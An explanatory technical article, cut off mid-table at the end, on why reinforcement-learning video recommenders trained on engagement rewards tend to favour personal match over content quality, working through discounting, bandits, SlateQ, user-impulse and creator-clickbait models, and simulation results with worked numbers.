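# Engagement rewards in reinforcement-learning recommenders, and why they favour personalisation over content quality

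## How a reinforcement-learning recommender works and what "quality" means in it

A recommender system selects a few items from a catalogue too large to browse and shows them to a particular user on a website or app. Video platforms, music services and online shops all use one. Most of these systems predict how the user will respond to each item at this moment and show the items with the best predictions. Researchers and companies have also built recommenders with reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a program (the agent) takes an action, receives a number (the reward), and gradually changes its behaviour to maximise the total reward. In a recommender, the reward usually comes from engagement, meaning measurable user behaviour such as clicks, watch time, likes, shares and return visits.

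Lechiakh and Maurer (2021) argued in *FEBR*, a simulation study of video recommendation, that if a system measures the quality of a state by engagement, its agent has an incentive to favour personalisation, the matching of items to an individual's interests, over high-quality content. The claim is plausible, but it uses "quality" both for a number computed from user behaviour (the quality of a state) and for a property of content that user behaviour may not reveal. Testing the claim requires knowing what the agent does with its reward and which kind of quality the test measured.

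### One session, step by step

Suppose that a user opens a video app. The recommender starts from a state, which summarises what she has watched, which suggestions she passed over, how long she stayed with each video and perhaps the time of day. It then selects a slate of three videos from a pool of candidates, and she chooses one or none. Ignoring all three can also be treated as a choice by adding an empty item to every slate, as Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019) explain in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*. She picks a lecture on volcanoes and watches four minutes of it, and the system records a reward of 4. The lecture and her response join her history, and her interest in volcanoes may have grown or shrunk a little. The recommender uses the new state to select the next slate, and the process repeats until she closes the app.

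Minutes watched are only one possible reward. Ie and colleagues define theirs as the degree of engagement and leave the metric open. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues, 2026) describes a music recommender trained on past listening sessions with a more specific reward. Each track earns 1 point for a like, plus 0.1 times the fraction of the track that the user played. A track played to the end therefore earns 1.1 points with a like and 0.1 without one. The system's designers chose these weights, which make one like count as much as ten complete plays.

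A recommender's policy is the rule it uses to choose what to show in each state. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the sum of the rewards over the session, usually with later rewards counting for less. The discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much less, so the return over three steps is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃. Suppose the recommender opens with the volcano lecture, and the user watches it for four minutes, ignores the next slate, and then watches a documentary for ten minutes. The rewards are 4, 0 and 10. If the recommender had opened with a prank video, the user would have watched for six minutes, then one, then two, giving rewards of 6, 1 and 2.

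| Discount factor | Return if the lecture comes first (4, 0, 10) | Return if the prank comes first (6, 1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 6.5 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 12.1 | 8.52 |

The user and the videos are the same in every row, but the better opening changes from the prank to the lecture at some γ between 0.5 and 0.9. Matveev and colleagues set γ to 0.9. Ie and colleagues use 1 in their simulations, where every session eventually ends. Even at 1, the agent adds up minutes watched, and the lecture is the better opening only because ten minutes of watching came after it.

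### Four families of agent

A myopic recommender maximises only the immediate reward, which is equivalent to setting the discount factor γ to 0. It usually estimates the probability that the user will click each candidate, then fills the slate with the highest-scoring ones. These estimates can still be personalised, since they can draw on the user's own history and match their tastes closely. However, a myopic recommender will never show the lecture in order to make the user more likely to watch the documentary later.

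Bandit algorithms are named after slot machines, because a gambler facing several machines has to find the one that pays best. They also treat each recommendation as a session of one step, but they use some recommendations to gather information. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) treats each news article as one machine. A click earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0, so an article's average reward is its click-through rate. An upper-confidence-bound rule adds a margin for uncertainty to each estimated average and shows the item with the highest total. Suppose sports videos have drawn clicks 10 per cent of the time with a margin of 1 point, and science videos 7 per cent with a margin of 6 because the user has seen so few of them. The rule picks science, 13 against 11. The margin shrinks as the user sees more science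 videos, so the rule keeps picking them only if the user clicks on them often enough. The paper's version of the rule uses features of the user and of the article. On records of over 33 million events from Yahoo's front page, it achieved 12.5 per cent more clicks than a standard bandit that treats all users alike, which gives some idea of how much personalisation can help when clicks are the reward.

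Q-learning estimates a value, Q, for each pair of state and slate. Q is the reward expected now plus the discounted return expected later if the agent chooses as well as possible from then on. After each step, the algorithm moves the old estimate part of the way towards a target, which is the reward just received plus γ times the best Q available in the next state. With an old estimate of 5, a reward of 4, a best next value of 8, γ at 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.1, the target is 4 + 7.2 = 11.2 and the new estimate is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 11.2 = 5.62. Over many sessions, these updates adjust the values of early choices to reflect the later rewards they led to. Q-learning over slates needs a lot of computation because there are so many possible slates. Ten candidates allow 120 different slates of three, and a thousand allow about 166 million. Full-slate Q-learning treats each slate as one indivisible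 action, which confines it to small problems. Ie and colleagues devised SlateQ, which learns values for single items and combines them.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy itself. REINFORCE, the best-known of them in recommendation, multiplies the return that followed each recommendation by the gradient of log π(a|s), which is the direction to move the policy's parameters to raise the probability of recommendation a in state s. Recommendations followed by high returns thus become more frequent. Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018) used REINFORCE in production at YouTube to choose among millions of videos. Their training data came from earlier versions of the recommender, which is risky because an item that the old system showed often can collect a lot of reward through exposure alone.

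*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) simulates the distortion with ten items, whose rewards rise from 1 for item 1 to 10 for item 10. The old system favoured low-reward items, showing item 1 ten times as often as item 10. Without correction, the learner learns to recommend each item with probability proportional to its reward times its past exposure. Items 5 and 6 then get about 14 per cent each, while item 10, the best, gets under 5 per cent. The correction weights each recorded recommendation by its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, which lets the learner find item 10.

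### Four things called quality

Suppose one of the candidates is a fast, well-edited twelve-minute video which promises that a juice diet will cure diabetes. Qualified reviewers rate it from −1 to 1 on four criteria, which are averaged under a scheme like that of Lechiakh and Maurer. They give it 0.4 for pedagogy, −1 for accuracy, −0.6 for importance and 0.8 for entertainment, so its expert-rated quality is −0.1. Entertainment makes up a quarter of that score, so even this expert rating includes some of the appeal that one might have wanted it to exclude. On accuracy alone, the video would have the lowest possible score.

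The average viewer enjoys the video's look and pace, whatever her interest in diabetes. The video therefore has high inherent quality, which Ie and colleagues define as "topic-independent attractiveness to the average user". Their simulation draws each item's inherent quality at random around an average for its topic. Users see the topic before they choose an item and discover its inherent quality only afterwards. A column headed "average quality" in this literature may well contain numbers of this kind, which involve no expert assessment.

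The user in the example watches eleven of the video's twelve minutes, which is excellent engagement. In a survey the next day, she gives it two stars out of five because the recipe never came. In production systems, "satisfaction" means this kind of stated rating. In simulators, the program computes satisfaction from the user's interest in an item and the item's quality, without a survey. The example video does well on average appeal and engagement, badly on stated satisfaction, and slightly below neutral with the experts.

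Some researchers combine several of these meanings. In *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Long-term User Engagement in Recommender Systems*, Zou, Song and colleagues (2019) propose a reward that is a weighted sum of clicks, browsing depth and a term that grows as the user returns sooner. They describe their aim as improving "the expected quality of all items" in the feed, and they take a short gap between visits as a sign of satisfaction. It may often be one, but *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) presents a model in which engagement keeps rising as a platform changes its content step by step, while the user's own benefit rises with one kind of content and falls with another. The platform cannot tell from rising engagement alone which of these is happening.

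People who work on ranking tend to treat engagement and quality as separate signals. In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), who include staff of Pinterest and LinkedIn, distinguish predicted engagement from proxies for item quality and from survey answers about single items. They find strong evidence that ranking by engagement increases user retention, and report that quality proxies and survey answers can increase it further. If so, engagement misses something about the items that users respond to in the long run.

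Average quality also depends on which items are counted. In *Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users*, Yao, Halpern and colleagues (2020) record separately the slate, the user's choice from it and the user's rating afterwards. Suppose a slate has two videos, a documentary with an expert rating of 0.8 and a clip with a rating of −0.4. The average quality of what the recommender shows is 0.2. If users pick the clip nine times out of ten, the average quality of what they watch is −0.28. A platform could greatly improve the quality of what it shows by putting a documentary on every slate, yet hardly change the quality of what people watch. Lechiakh and Maurer count only the videos that users clicked on.

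### Why the experiments use simulated users

It is hard to work out from a platform's records how well different agents would have done on quality, because the records contain responses only to what the old system recommended. If it never offered a user a documentary after dinner, we cannot tell from the records whether she would have watched one. For single recommendations, however, Li and colleagues argue that records of randomly chosen articles are enough to evaluate any bandit reliably, provided that the interactions are independent of one another.

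Recommendations within a session are not independent, because each one changes the state in which the next is made. Correcting by probability ratios still works in principle, but the ratios for each recommendation are now multiplied together. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to make each of ten recorded recommendations, that session gets a weight of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and a few such sessions can dominate the estimate.

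Testing the agents on live users would answer the question directly, but Zou and colleagues warn that an agent which learns from scratch needs a very large number of interactions, and that its immature recommendations would harm or annoy users. Seven years later, *Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026) gives much the same reasons for using simulation: online exploration is often infeasible, and safety and fairness are hard to test with logs.

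Simulation also helps researchers separate a recommender's effects from its users' existing tastes. Yao and colleagues ask how to tell whether a food recommender fosters unhealthy eating or merely reflects the tastes of people who like dessert. If a researcher fixes those tastes in advance and runs two recommenders on the same simulated users, systematic differences in what the users eat come from the recommenders.

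RecSim, Google's open-source simulation platform, lets researchers create artificial users and items with whatever traits they choose and run a recommender on them (Mladenov and Hsu, 2019). After each slate of recommendations, explicit rules determine which item the user picks and how the user's interests and satisfaction change.

The platform's designers do not claim that it fully reproduces real behaviour, and they do not expect anyone to deploy a policy trained in it. *Beyond Action Imitation* (2026) criticises simulators of this type for reproducing clicks and skips but giving little insight into how users decide. Results can also vary widely with the settings, as in a small study by Ie, Hsu and colleagues (2019) in *RECSIM*. Their agents earned reward for clicks from users whose interests they could not observe. The study compared a greedy agent, which knew how users choose but only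 what the average user likes, with an upper-confidence-bound bandit, which learned from each user's own clicks. The experimenters designed two populations of users. In the first, the greedy agent reached a click rate of 9.59 per cent and the bandit 9.76. In the second, where interest in a topic influenced users' choices more than an item's quality did, the greedy agent reached 17.56 per cent and the bandit 25.17. Learning individual tastes therefore raised clicks by about 2 per cent in the first population and 43 per cent in the second.

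## Why an engagement reward favours personal match over quality

Before a user opens a video, she can usually tell what it is about, but she has to watch it to find out how good it is. A close match between the topic and her interests therefore directly raises the chance of a click. Quality can raise the reward only through how long she watches and what she does later, both of which depend on her clicking first.

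### Two videos and one slot

Suppose a recommender has one slot to fill and earns a reward of 1 for each minute watched. Video A is about the user's favourite subject, so she will click on it with probability 0.6 and watch for 5 minutes if she does. Video B is better, but its subject interests her less, so she will click on it with probability 0.35 and watch for 6 minutes if she does. The expected immediate reward is 0.6 × 5 = 3.0 for A and 0.35 × 6 = 2.1 for B, so a myopic recommender shows A.

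B's quality does add to its reward here, since B holds the user 20 per cent longer than A. But A attracts 71 per cent more clicks, so B would have to hold her for about 8.6 minutes to match A's reward. If the reward counted clicks instead of minutes, holding her longer would not increase B's reward.

Suppose watching B adds d minutes of engagement at the next step, perhaps because it leaves the user curious about a new subject, while watching A adds nothing. The expected return from B becomes 0.35 × (6 + γd), where γ is the discount factor. B has the higher expected return when γd exceeds 0.9/0.35, or about 2.57 minutes. If the extra engagement comes ten steps later, γ¹⁰ replaces γ.

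| Discount factor | Extra minutes B needs at the next step | Extra minutes B needs ten steps later |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No amount is enough | No amount is enough |
| 0.5 | More than 5.14 | More than 2,633 (about 44 hours) |
| 0.95 | More than 2.71 | More than 4.29 |

For any two videos, let c be the probability of a click, m the minutes watched after a click, and d the later minutes that watching adds, k steps afterwards. B wins when

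γᵏ × [c(B)d(B) − c(A)d(A)] > c(A)m(A) − c(B)m(B).

The left-hand side is B's lead in discounted later reward, and the right-hand side is A's lead in immediate reward. A low click probability lowers B's immediate reward and also its later reward, because a video cannot improve the later behaviour of people who never open it. How much B needs to add later also depends on A's later effect. If γ is 0.95 and the effects arrive at the next step, B needs 4.42 extra minutes when A also adds one minute, but only about one when A puts the user off and loses a minute.

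The inequality holds whatever the reason c(A) is high. The video may suit this user's tastes unusually well, or it may have a misleading thumbnail that works on everybody. An engagement reward favours both over quality that the user cannot see in advance.

### What has to be true for quality to win

The agent favours the higher-quality video only if watching that video raises later engagement, the agent's horizon includes that engagement, and the agent can detect the effect in its data.

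Whether quality raises later engagement depends on the users and on the kind of quality. A doctor's video explaining that a juice diet does not cure diabetes may settle the user's question in three minutes and end her session. Its d is then negative, however highly the experts rate it. In the SlateQ simulations, the designers made better videos use up less of the user's time budget. An agent trained on engagement will favour quality there, but only because better videos leave more time for further viewing.

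The horizon depends partly on the discount factor, as the table shows, and partly on when the designers stop counting rewards. If they sum rewards over a single session and B's benefit is that the user comes back next week, B gets no credit for that return, even with γ at 1.

A recommendation's effect on later behaviour is hard to detect because later behaviour has many causes. In *RECSIM*, Ie and colleagues give the example of a user who may turn off a song because she dislikes it or because someone rang her doorbell. As a rough calculation, if users watch A for exactly 5 minutes and B for exactly 6, the recommender has to show each video about 70 times before A's lead in immediate reward reaches two standard errors. Suppose that B adds 4 minutes at the next step and γ is 0.95, so that B's true advantage in total return is 0.43 minutes. If returns vary between sessions with a standard deviation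 of 20 minutes, the recommender has to show each video about 17,300 times to detect that advantage with the same confidence. Effects that build up over weeks or months of viewing are even harder to detect.

The agent also has to recognise good videos before it shows them. If its data describe videos only by topic, it will average B's later effect over every video on B's topic. Suppose half of those videos add 6 minutes and half add nothing. The agent learns an average of 3 minutes, which is enough for it to choose videos on that topic at a discount factor of 0.95, but it recommends the good and the bad ones alike.

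### How much it pays to learn a user's tastes

The inequality gives the direction of the incentive but not its size. Ie and colleagues' small study comparing a greedy agent with a bandit gives some idea of that, at least for simulated users. Each user saw one item at a time, and the probability of a click depended on the sum of her interest in the topic and the item's quality, so quality could raise the reward more easily than in the two-video example.

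Random recommendations had a click rate of 7.86 per cent in a population where topic affinity (the user's interest in the topic) mattered little, and 14.97 per cent in one where it mattered a lot. UCB1, an upper-confidence-bound bandit algorithm, raised the first rate by 1.90 percentage points (a 24 per cent increase) and the second by 10.20 points (68 per cent).

The greedy agent, which used only the average user's tastes, helps to show where those gains came from. When affinity had little effect, it gained 1.73 points over random recommendation, about nine-tenths of the bandit's gain. When affinity had a large effect, it gained 2.59 points, only a quarter of the bandit's gain. This comparison is approximate because the two agents started with different information. Still, when people's interests strongly influence what they open, most of the available reward comes from finding out what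 each person likes, so an agent that maximises clicks will learn to do that first.

Planning ahead brought no further gain. In the high-affinity population, full-slate Q-learning reached 23.28 per cent and a simpler table-based version reached 20.16 per cent, both below the bandit. This is unsurprising, because the users' interests never changed and an agent could improve its later rewards only by learning more about them.

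The study measured clicks but did not report the quality of the items users chose, so it does not show how much quality the personalised agent gave up. The bandit may even have gained some quality, because it tracked click rates by topic and topics differed in average quality.

### When the extra minutes are minutes the user regrets

So far, later engagement has counted in B's favour, but a video might also add later minutes by making the user keep watching against her better judgement. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan model this possibility in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. They assume a platform that wants to benefit its users but can observe only how long they stay.

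The paper models a user as having two decision-makers. The impulsive "system 1" reacts to the item in front of her. The deliberate "system 2" looks ahead, and its preferences count as her real ones in the model. She receives a stream of items, each worth v on average to system 2 while system 2 remains interested. After each item, that interest continues with probability q, which the paper calls the span of the content. For every item, she also gives up W, the value of whatever else she could be doing.

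If system 1 alone were absent, she would leave as soon as her interest ran out. However, each item also hooks system 1 with probability p, the content's "moreishness", and she then goes on to the next item automatically. System 2 knows this about her and visits the platform only if it expects the whole session to be worthwhile. When she does visit, the expected results are

- session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)
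- net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the items she wanted, and the second covers those she watched because she could not stop. If the net benefit would be negative, she stays away and both values are zero. With W = 1, the formulas give these results for five kinds of content.

| Content | Span q | Moreishness p | Value v | Items per session | Net benefit |
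|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Longer-lasting interest | 0.875 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.75 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| As moreish as she will accept | 0.8 | 0.833 | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| Padded out | 0.9 | 0 | 1.4 | 10 | 4 |

A session averaging eight items may give the user a benefit of 8 or only 2. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the platform can change only moreishness, the content that maximises session length gives the user a net benefit of exactly zero. Any further increase in moreishness makes her quit altogether, so engagement climbs steadily and then collapses.

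This weakens the idea that a longer horizon will protect quality. The maximum in the proof already accounts for the user's decision to stay away. An agent that counted lost visits would learn to stop just short of driving her off, which avoids the collapse but still leaves her with almost no benefit.

The result assumes that the platform can make content more moreish without making it more enjoyable. Suppose instead that more moreish content is also more enjoyable, so that v rises from 2 in step with p. The user's benefit then grows from 5 to about 6.5 as p rises to 0.55, and falls after that. Maximising engagement would push p to about 0.9, where sessions last 14.5 items and the benefit is again zero.

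The problem also arises without impulsiveness. In the last row of the table, p is zero, and the padded content still doubles the session while lowering the benefit from 5 to 4. The paper's example is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the most engaging content is strictly worse for the user than the content that is best for her, it must either be more moreish or have a longer span and a lower value per item.

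The same analysis shows that maximising session length does the user little harm if all the available content has low moreishness and nearly equal value. If p never exceeds 0.05, values stay within 0.05 of 2, and the user's best session has five items, the bound limits her loss to about 0.61, out of a possible benefit of around 5. If p can be as high as 0.5, the limit rises to 2.55, which is a much weaker guarantee.

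They also extend the model to slates, where previews can tempt system 1 before the user chooses. If each item has a 0.2 probability of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 49 per cent for a slate of three and 67 per cent for a slate of five. Longer slates also give system 2 better options. In their calculations, the slate size that maximises engagement tends to be larger than the one that is best for the user. They also construct a case where it is smaller, because a user who fears getting hooked becomes quicker to leave.

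These conclusions depend on the model's assumptions about users. In the model, users correctly predict how much they will enjoy a visit. If real users underestimate how long they will stay, they may keep returning even though the visits leave them worse off, and maximising engagement could make their net benefit negative rather than zero. The model also leaves out habits and treats the items in a session as independent draws from an unchanging pool, which would not hold for a recommender that learns during the session. It does not measure how moreish any real platform is. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) makes the related argument that clicks and views mostly reflect fast, emotional reactions, so systems trained on them learn what people react to rather than what they would choose on reflection.

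Additional data could help a platform find out which situation it is in. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking users about their sessions and comparing the answers with session length. In their model, the reported benefit eventually rises with session length if the content's span exceeds its moreishness, and eventually falls if moreishness exceeds span. A platform could also insert suggested breaks and see whether people leave at once, or check whether longer sessions coincide with fewer people visiting.

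A user who knows that her impulses mislead the recommender might try to correct it. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) extends the model to this case. System 2 now decides whether to open an item, and system 1 decides how long she stays. Suppose a tempting item holds her for 10 minutes and a more worthwhile one for 6. If she opens whatever she sees, a recommender that maximises engagement will never show her the worthwhile item. To change that, she has to open the tempting one less than 60 per cent of the time, which brings its expected engagement below the worthwhile item's 6 minutes. The calculation is the same as for the two videos, except that she now chooses the click probability.

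Each time a user refuses the tempting item, she gives up some immediate enjoyment, and her recommendations improve only later. Shirali proves that users must therefore look beyond a critical horizon to steer the recommender towards what they value. Users who don't look that far ahead keep getting the tempting item. Steering is harder when other users really do prefer that item, because the recommender has to work out which group each user belongs to. A small signal that takes effort, such as an extra click on a button that brings no benefit in itself, shortens the critical horizon considerably. The proof assumes that the recommender already knows how each group behaves and that it responds optimally, so it does not cover the period when the system is still learning.

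### When creators respond to the reward

The two videos were fixed before the recommender chose between them, but on a real platform people make videos partly in response to what the recommender promotes. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model this as a game between two or more creators, each of whom makes one item. Each creator chooses the item's quality and how many "gaming tricks", such as sensational headlines, to use. Users like quality and dislike tricks, but both raise engagement, and tricks do so with less effort.

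After the creators have committed to their items, a user arrives with some tolerance for tricks, which the platform knows. The platform rules out any item that would be worse for her than leaving, then shows her the remaining item with the highest engagement. The creator of that item receives a payoff of 1, and every creator bears the production cost of his own item.

In their simplest example, an item's engagement equals its quality plus its tricks. Each unit of quality takes the creator 1 unit of effort, and each unit of tricks takes g, which is at least 0 and less than 1. The user's benefit is the item's quality, minus its tricks divided by her tolerance, plus a baseline she would get from an item made with no effort. Suppose her tolerance is 1 and the baseline is zero. A creator who uses 0.6 units of tricks must supply at least 0.6 units of quality, or the platform will not show his item.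 A rival can beat him with 0.7 of each. Competition therefore pushes quality and tricks up together, and the user gets no net benefit.

Immorlica and colleagues prove a general version of this pattern. If all users have the same tolerance for tricks, and tricks take effort to add, then in equilibrium an item with more tricks has at least the same quality as one with fewer. This is because creators need the quality to make users tolerate the tricks.

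Making tricks harder therefore lowers the quality of what users consume. With two creators and the numbers above, average quality is 2/3 when tricks take no effort. It falls to 4/9 when g is 0.5, because creators still need tricks to compete and have less effort left for quality. The paper concludes that platforms might improve quality by publishing their ranking metric, which would make it easier to game. But quality consumed is a poor measure of what users gain here. If the platform ranked by quality alone, average quality would also be 2/3, but creators would use no tricks and the user's average benefit would be 2/3 instead of zero.

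Several of the results change when users differ in their tolerance.

| Result of ranking by engagement | All users equally tolerant | Users differ |
|---|---|---|
| Quality consumed, compared with ranking by quality | Equal if tricks are free, otherwise lower | Can be much lower even if tricks are free |
| Engagement, compared with ranking by quality | At least as high | Can be lower |
| User benefit, compared with random recommendations | Lower if the baseline is positive, otherwise both are zero | Can be higher or lower |

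Quality and engagement are lower because creators divide up the audience. If users' tolerance levels are far enough apart, a creator cannot compete for everyone at once and so aims at one group. The creator can then expect to win only a small share of users, too few to justify spending much on quality. In one construction with N groups and free tricks, average quality consumed is at most 1/N, while ranking by quality keeps it at 2/3. Fitting content closely to each group therefore reduces quality, although these groups differ in what they tolerate rather than in the topics they like.

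Whether random recommendations serve the user better than ranking by engagement depends heavily on how much an item made with no effort is worth to her. Suppose it is worth 0.5. Random recommendations give creators no reason to do anything, so she gets 0.5. If tricks are free, ranking by engagement leads creators to add them until that 0.5 is gone. If effortless content were worth nothing to her, random recommendations would be no better for her than ranking by engagement.

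All of these results assume that users can judge an item before they consume it, which Immorlica and colleagues acknowledge is often untrue. The assumption matters because creators have to combine tricks with quality only if users can refuse bad items. If a user cannot tell in advance and clicks anyway, a creator in their example does best to put all their effort into tricks, which produce the same engagement with less effort. The advice to make tricks easier would then be bad advice. For platforms that reward clicks, Immorlica and colleagues suggest treating the user's refusal as a decision to quit the platform. The risk of losing users restores some pressure for quality, but the platform loses a user only after she has had a bad experience.

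The evidence from real content is thin. The paper uses survey answers from 1,730 Twitter users about the top ten tweets in their personalised and chronological feeds. It measures tricks by the anger readers saw in a tweet, and quality by the tweet's number of "favorites". The rank correlation between them is 0.131 in the personalised feed and 0.086 in the chronological one. Both are positive, as the theory predicts, but weak, and the correlation is almost zero for non-political tweets in the chronological feed. A bigger problem is that favourites are themselves a form of engagement, so if anger attracts favourites, the same correlation would appear even if angry tweets were no better than the rest.

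Creators also give an engagement-driven platform a reason to promote quality. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (Chen, Li and Preuss, 2026) models a viewer who benefits from an item only if it belongs to her preferred category, and then in proportion to its quality. Creators want attention, but higher quality takes more effort. If the platform showed viewers everything in their category regardless of quality, extra effort would bring a creator no extra attention, so he would make none. The algorithm that earns the most advertising revenue therefore gives better work more exposure. It even shows viewers some items that are not worth their time, because the larger audience encourages creators to put in more effort, which improves the items for other viewers.

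To learn such a policy, a recommender would need to be rewarded for how its recommendations affect the future catalogue. The agents in *RECSIM* cannot learn it because Ie and colleagues assume that what happens with one user has no effect on any other. An agent trained on one user's session at a time gets no reward for the better videos that its choices might lead creators to make.

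## The SlateQ experiments: engagement-rewarded agents that raised quality

In 2019, Ie and colleagues trained recommenders on engagement alone in a simulated video service, and the agents that planned ahead chose better videos than the myopic ones. This was possible because the designers made better videos lengthen the session, had the agents count reward until the session ended, and let them see how good a video was before recommending it. "Quality" here means a video's inherent quality, not an expert rating.

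### How the simulated users behave

Every video belongs to one of 20 topics. Fourteen topics are low-quality, with average quality spread evenly from −3 to 0, and six are high-quality, with averages spread evenly from 0 to 3. A video's quality varies around its topic's average. At each step, the simulator draws ten candidate videos, and the agent picks three for the slate.

A user starts with a random level of interest in each topic, from −1 (completely uninterested) to 1 (fully interested). Interest is unrelated to quality, and poor topics outnumber good ones, so her favourite topic is more likely to be a poor one. She sees the topics of the three videos but not their quality, and she picks one or none based only on her interest. Her satisfaction after watching a video depends only on its quality. The simulator allows satisfaction to depend on any mixture of interest and quality, and Ie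 and colleagues describe their choice as extreme.

Watching also changes her interests. If her interest in cookery is 0.6, a cookery video has an 80 per cent chance of increasing it and a 20 per cent chance of reducing it. At −0.6 the odds are reversed, so showing her a topic she dislikes will usually make her dislike it more. An agent is therefore most likely to increase her interest in a higher-quality topic if she already likes it a little.

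According to the written description, strong interests change less than neutral ones. The printed formula contradicts this, because it never moves an interest of zero and its "positive" changes pull interests towards zero. The written version is probably the intended one, since *Batch-Constrained Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Session-based Recommendation* (2020), which uses the same environment, also describes a high interest as likely to rise after viewing.

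Each user has 200 units of time for the session, and the agent does not know this number. Every video lasts 4 units, but a good one gives some of that time back and a bad one takes more:

time used = 4 − (0.9/3.4) × 4 × quality ≈ 4 − 1.06 × quality

| Quality of the video | Time used | Videos per session if all had this quality |
|---|---|---|
| +3 | 0.82 | 243 |
| +1 | 2.94 | 68 |
| 0 | 4 | 50 |
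| −1 | 5.06 | 40 |
| −3 | 7.18 | 28 |

The last column assumes that the user never skips a slate. Each skip uses 0.5 units. A user who watched only the best topic would thus see almost nine times as many videos as one who watched only the worst, so quality raises engagement by construction.

The reward is the degree of engagement. *SLATEQ* (Ie, Jain and colleagues, 2019), the shorter conference version, lists the quality of engagement as another dimension of a user's response but does not include it in the reward. Neither version states the reward for a single video, but the reported totals are consistent with 4 units for each video watched. If so, a good video and a bad one bring the same immediate reward, and a myopic agent gains nothing by favouring the good one.

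### Working out what a slate is worth

An agent that plans ahead needs the long-term value of each slate, and there are 1,140 ways to combine three of the 20 topics. SlateQ avoids learning a separate value for each combination by assuming that the user watches at most one video from a slate, and that her next state and the reward depend only on what she watched. The second assumption would fail if an unopened thumbnail made her curious about a subject and changed what she clicked later. Ie and colleagues acknowledge this but consider the assumption a reasonable simplification.

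Let Q̄(s, i) be the long-term value of video i once a user in state s has chosen it. This is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state that follows. The value of a slate A is then

Q(s, A) = Σ P(i | s, A) × Q̄(s, i),

where P(i | s, A) is the probability that she chooses video i from that slate, and the sum includes the option of choosing nothing. The formula follows directly from the two assumptions. The slate's expected reward is an average of the videos' rewards, weighted by how likely she is to choose each one. Its expected future value is an average with the same weights, so the two can be added video by video.

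Suppose a slate contains a prank clip and a documentary. Picking the clip has a long-term value of 8 minutes of engagement, picking the documentary 10 minutes, and picking nothing 0. The user is twice as likely to pick the clip as the documentary, and equally likely to pick the documentary or nothing, so the slate is worth 0.5 × 8 + 0.25 × 10 = 6.5 minutes. If a second documentary with the same appeal and value replaces the clip, each option has a probability of one third, and the slate is worth 6.67 minutes. The slate with the clip is worth less because the clip takes clicks away from the more valuable documentary.

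These numbers are adapted from an example in which Ie and colleagues show that quick methods of filling a slate can miss the best one. The quickest, top-k, multiplies each video's appeal by its long-term value and picks the videos with the highest scores. The clip scores 2 × 8 = 16 and each documentary scores 10, so top-k puts the clip first. A greedy method adds one video at a time and accounts for those already on the slate, but it also starts with the clip. To find the best slate for certain, the agent has to solve a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem that computers can solve efficiently.

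The agent can learn the videos' values with the Q-learning update, which assumes the best possible next slate, or with SARSA, a variant that uses the slate the current policy shows next. Either way, what the agent learns about a volcano lecture on one slate applies to every slate that contains the lecture. Full-slate Q-learning can't carry over what it learns in this way, and it took about six times as long to train.

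### Longer sessions and better videos

Ie and colleagues tested each trained agent on 5,000 simulated users. The table shows five of the ten strategies in their main comparison. The last column is a rough calculation from their figures.

| Strategy | Average return | Average quality | Slates skipped per session (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 159.2 | −0.593 | 32 |
| Myopic, top-k slates | 166.3 | −0.543 | 20 |
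| SARSA, top-k slates | 168.4 | −0.491 | 19 |
| SARSA, greedy slates | 172.1 | −0.388 | 20 |
| Q-learning, exact slates | 174.6 | −0.306 | 23 |

We can estimate the number of skips if we assume that the return counts 4 units for each video watched and that the average quality refers to those videos. Random recommendation's return of 159.2 then corresponds to about 40 videos. At an average quality of −0.593, each video uses 4.63 units of the user's time, so together they use 184 units. The remaining 16 units are enough for 32 skips.

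These estimates suggest that the myopic agent and the best Q-learning agent improved engagement in different ways. Compared with random recommendation, the myopic agent cut skips by more than a third but hardly changed quality. The Q-learning agent raised quality by 0.24 points over the myopic agent, with slightly more skips. With the same users and the same reward, the longer horizon therefore shifted recommendations from personal match towards quality.

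The myopic agent's small improvement in quality could arise without the agent favouring good videos. Users who happen to like good topics stay longer, so they may account for a larger share of the videos watched.

The best agent improved quality by 0.29 points over random recommendation, on a scale where topic averages run from −3 to 3. Ie and colleagues describe this as a 48 per cent improvement, but that percentage depends on the scale's arbitrary zero point.

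The method of filling the slate had a large effect. When SARSA used the greedy method instead of top-k, its return rose by 3.7 and quality by 0.10. With top-k slates, SARSA and top-k-trained Q-learning both had a return of 168.4. Top-k can waste a slot on an appealing video that draws clicks away from better ones, as with the clip and the documentaries, which may explain much of the greedy method's advantage.

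Quality also rose partly because each skip used only 0.5 units of the user's time. Under random recommendation, users skipped about 0.8 slates for every video they watched, which used about 0.4 units. Eliminating every skip would therefore save only as much time as raising average quality by 0.38 points. If a skip used 4 units, eliminating them all would be worth about 3 points of quality, and an agent with the same long horizon would have much more reason to match the user's tastes.

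### When the agent with better videos earns less

In a second comparison, full-slate Q-learning achieved higher quality than SARSA but a lower return.

| Strategy | Average return | Average quality | Slates skipped per session (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 160.6 | −0.610 | 27 |
| Full-slate Q-learning | 164.2 | −0.507 | 28 |
| SARSA, top-k slates | 170.7 | −0.534 | 10 |

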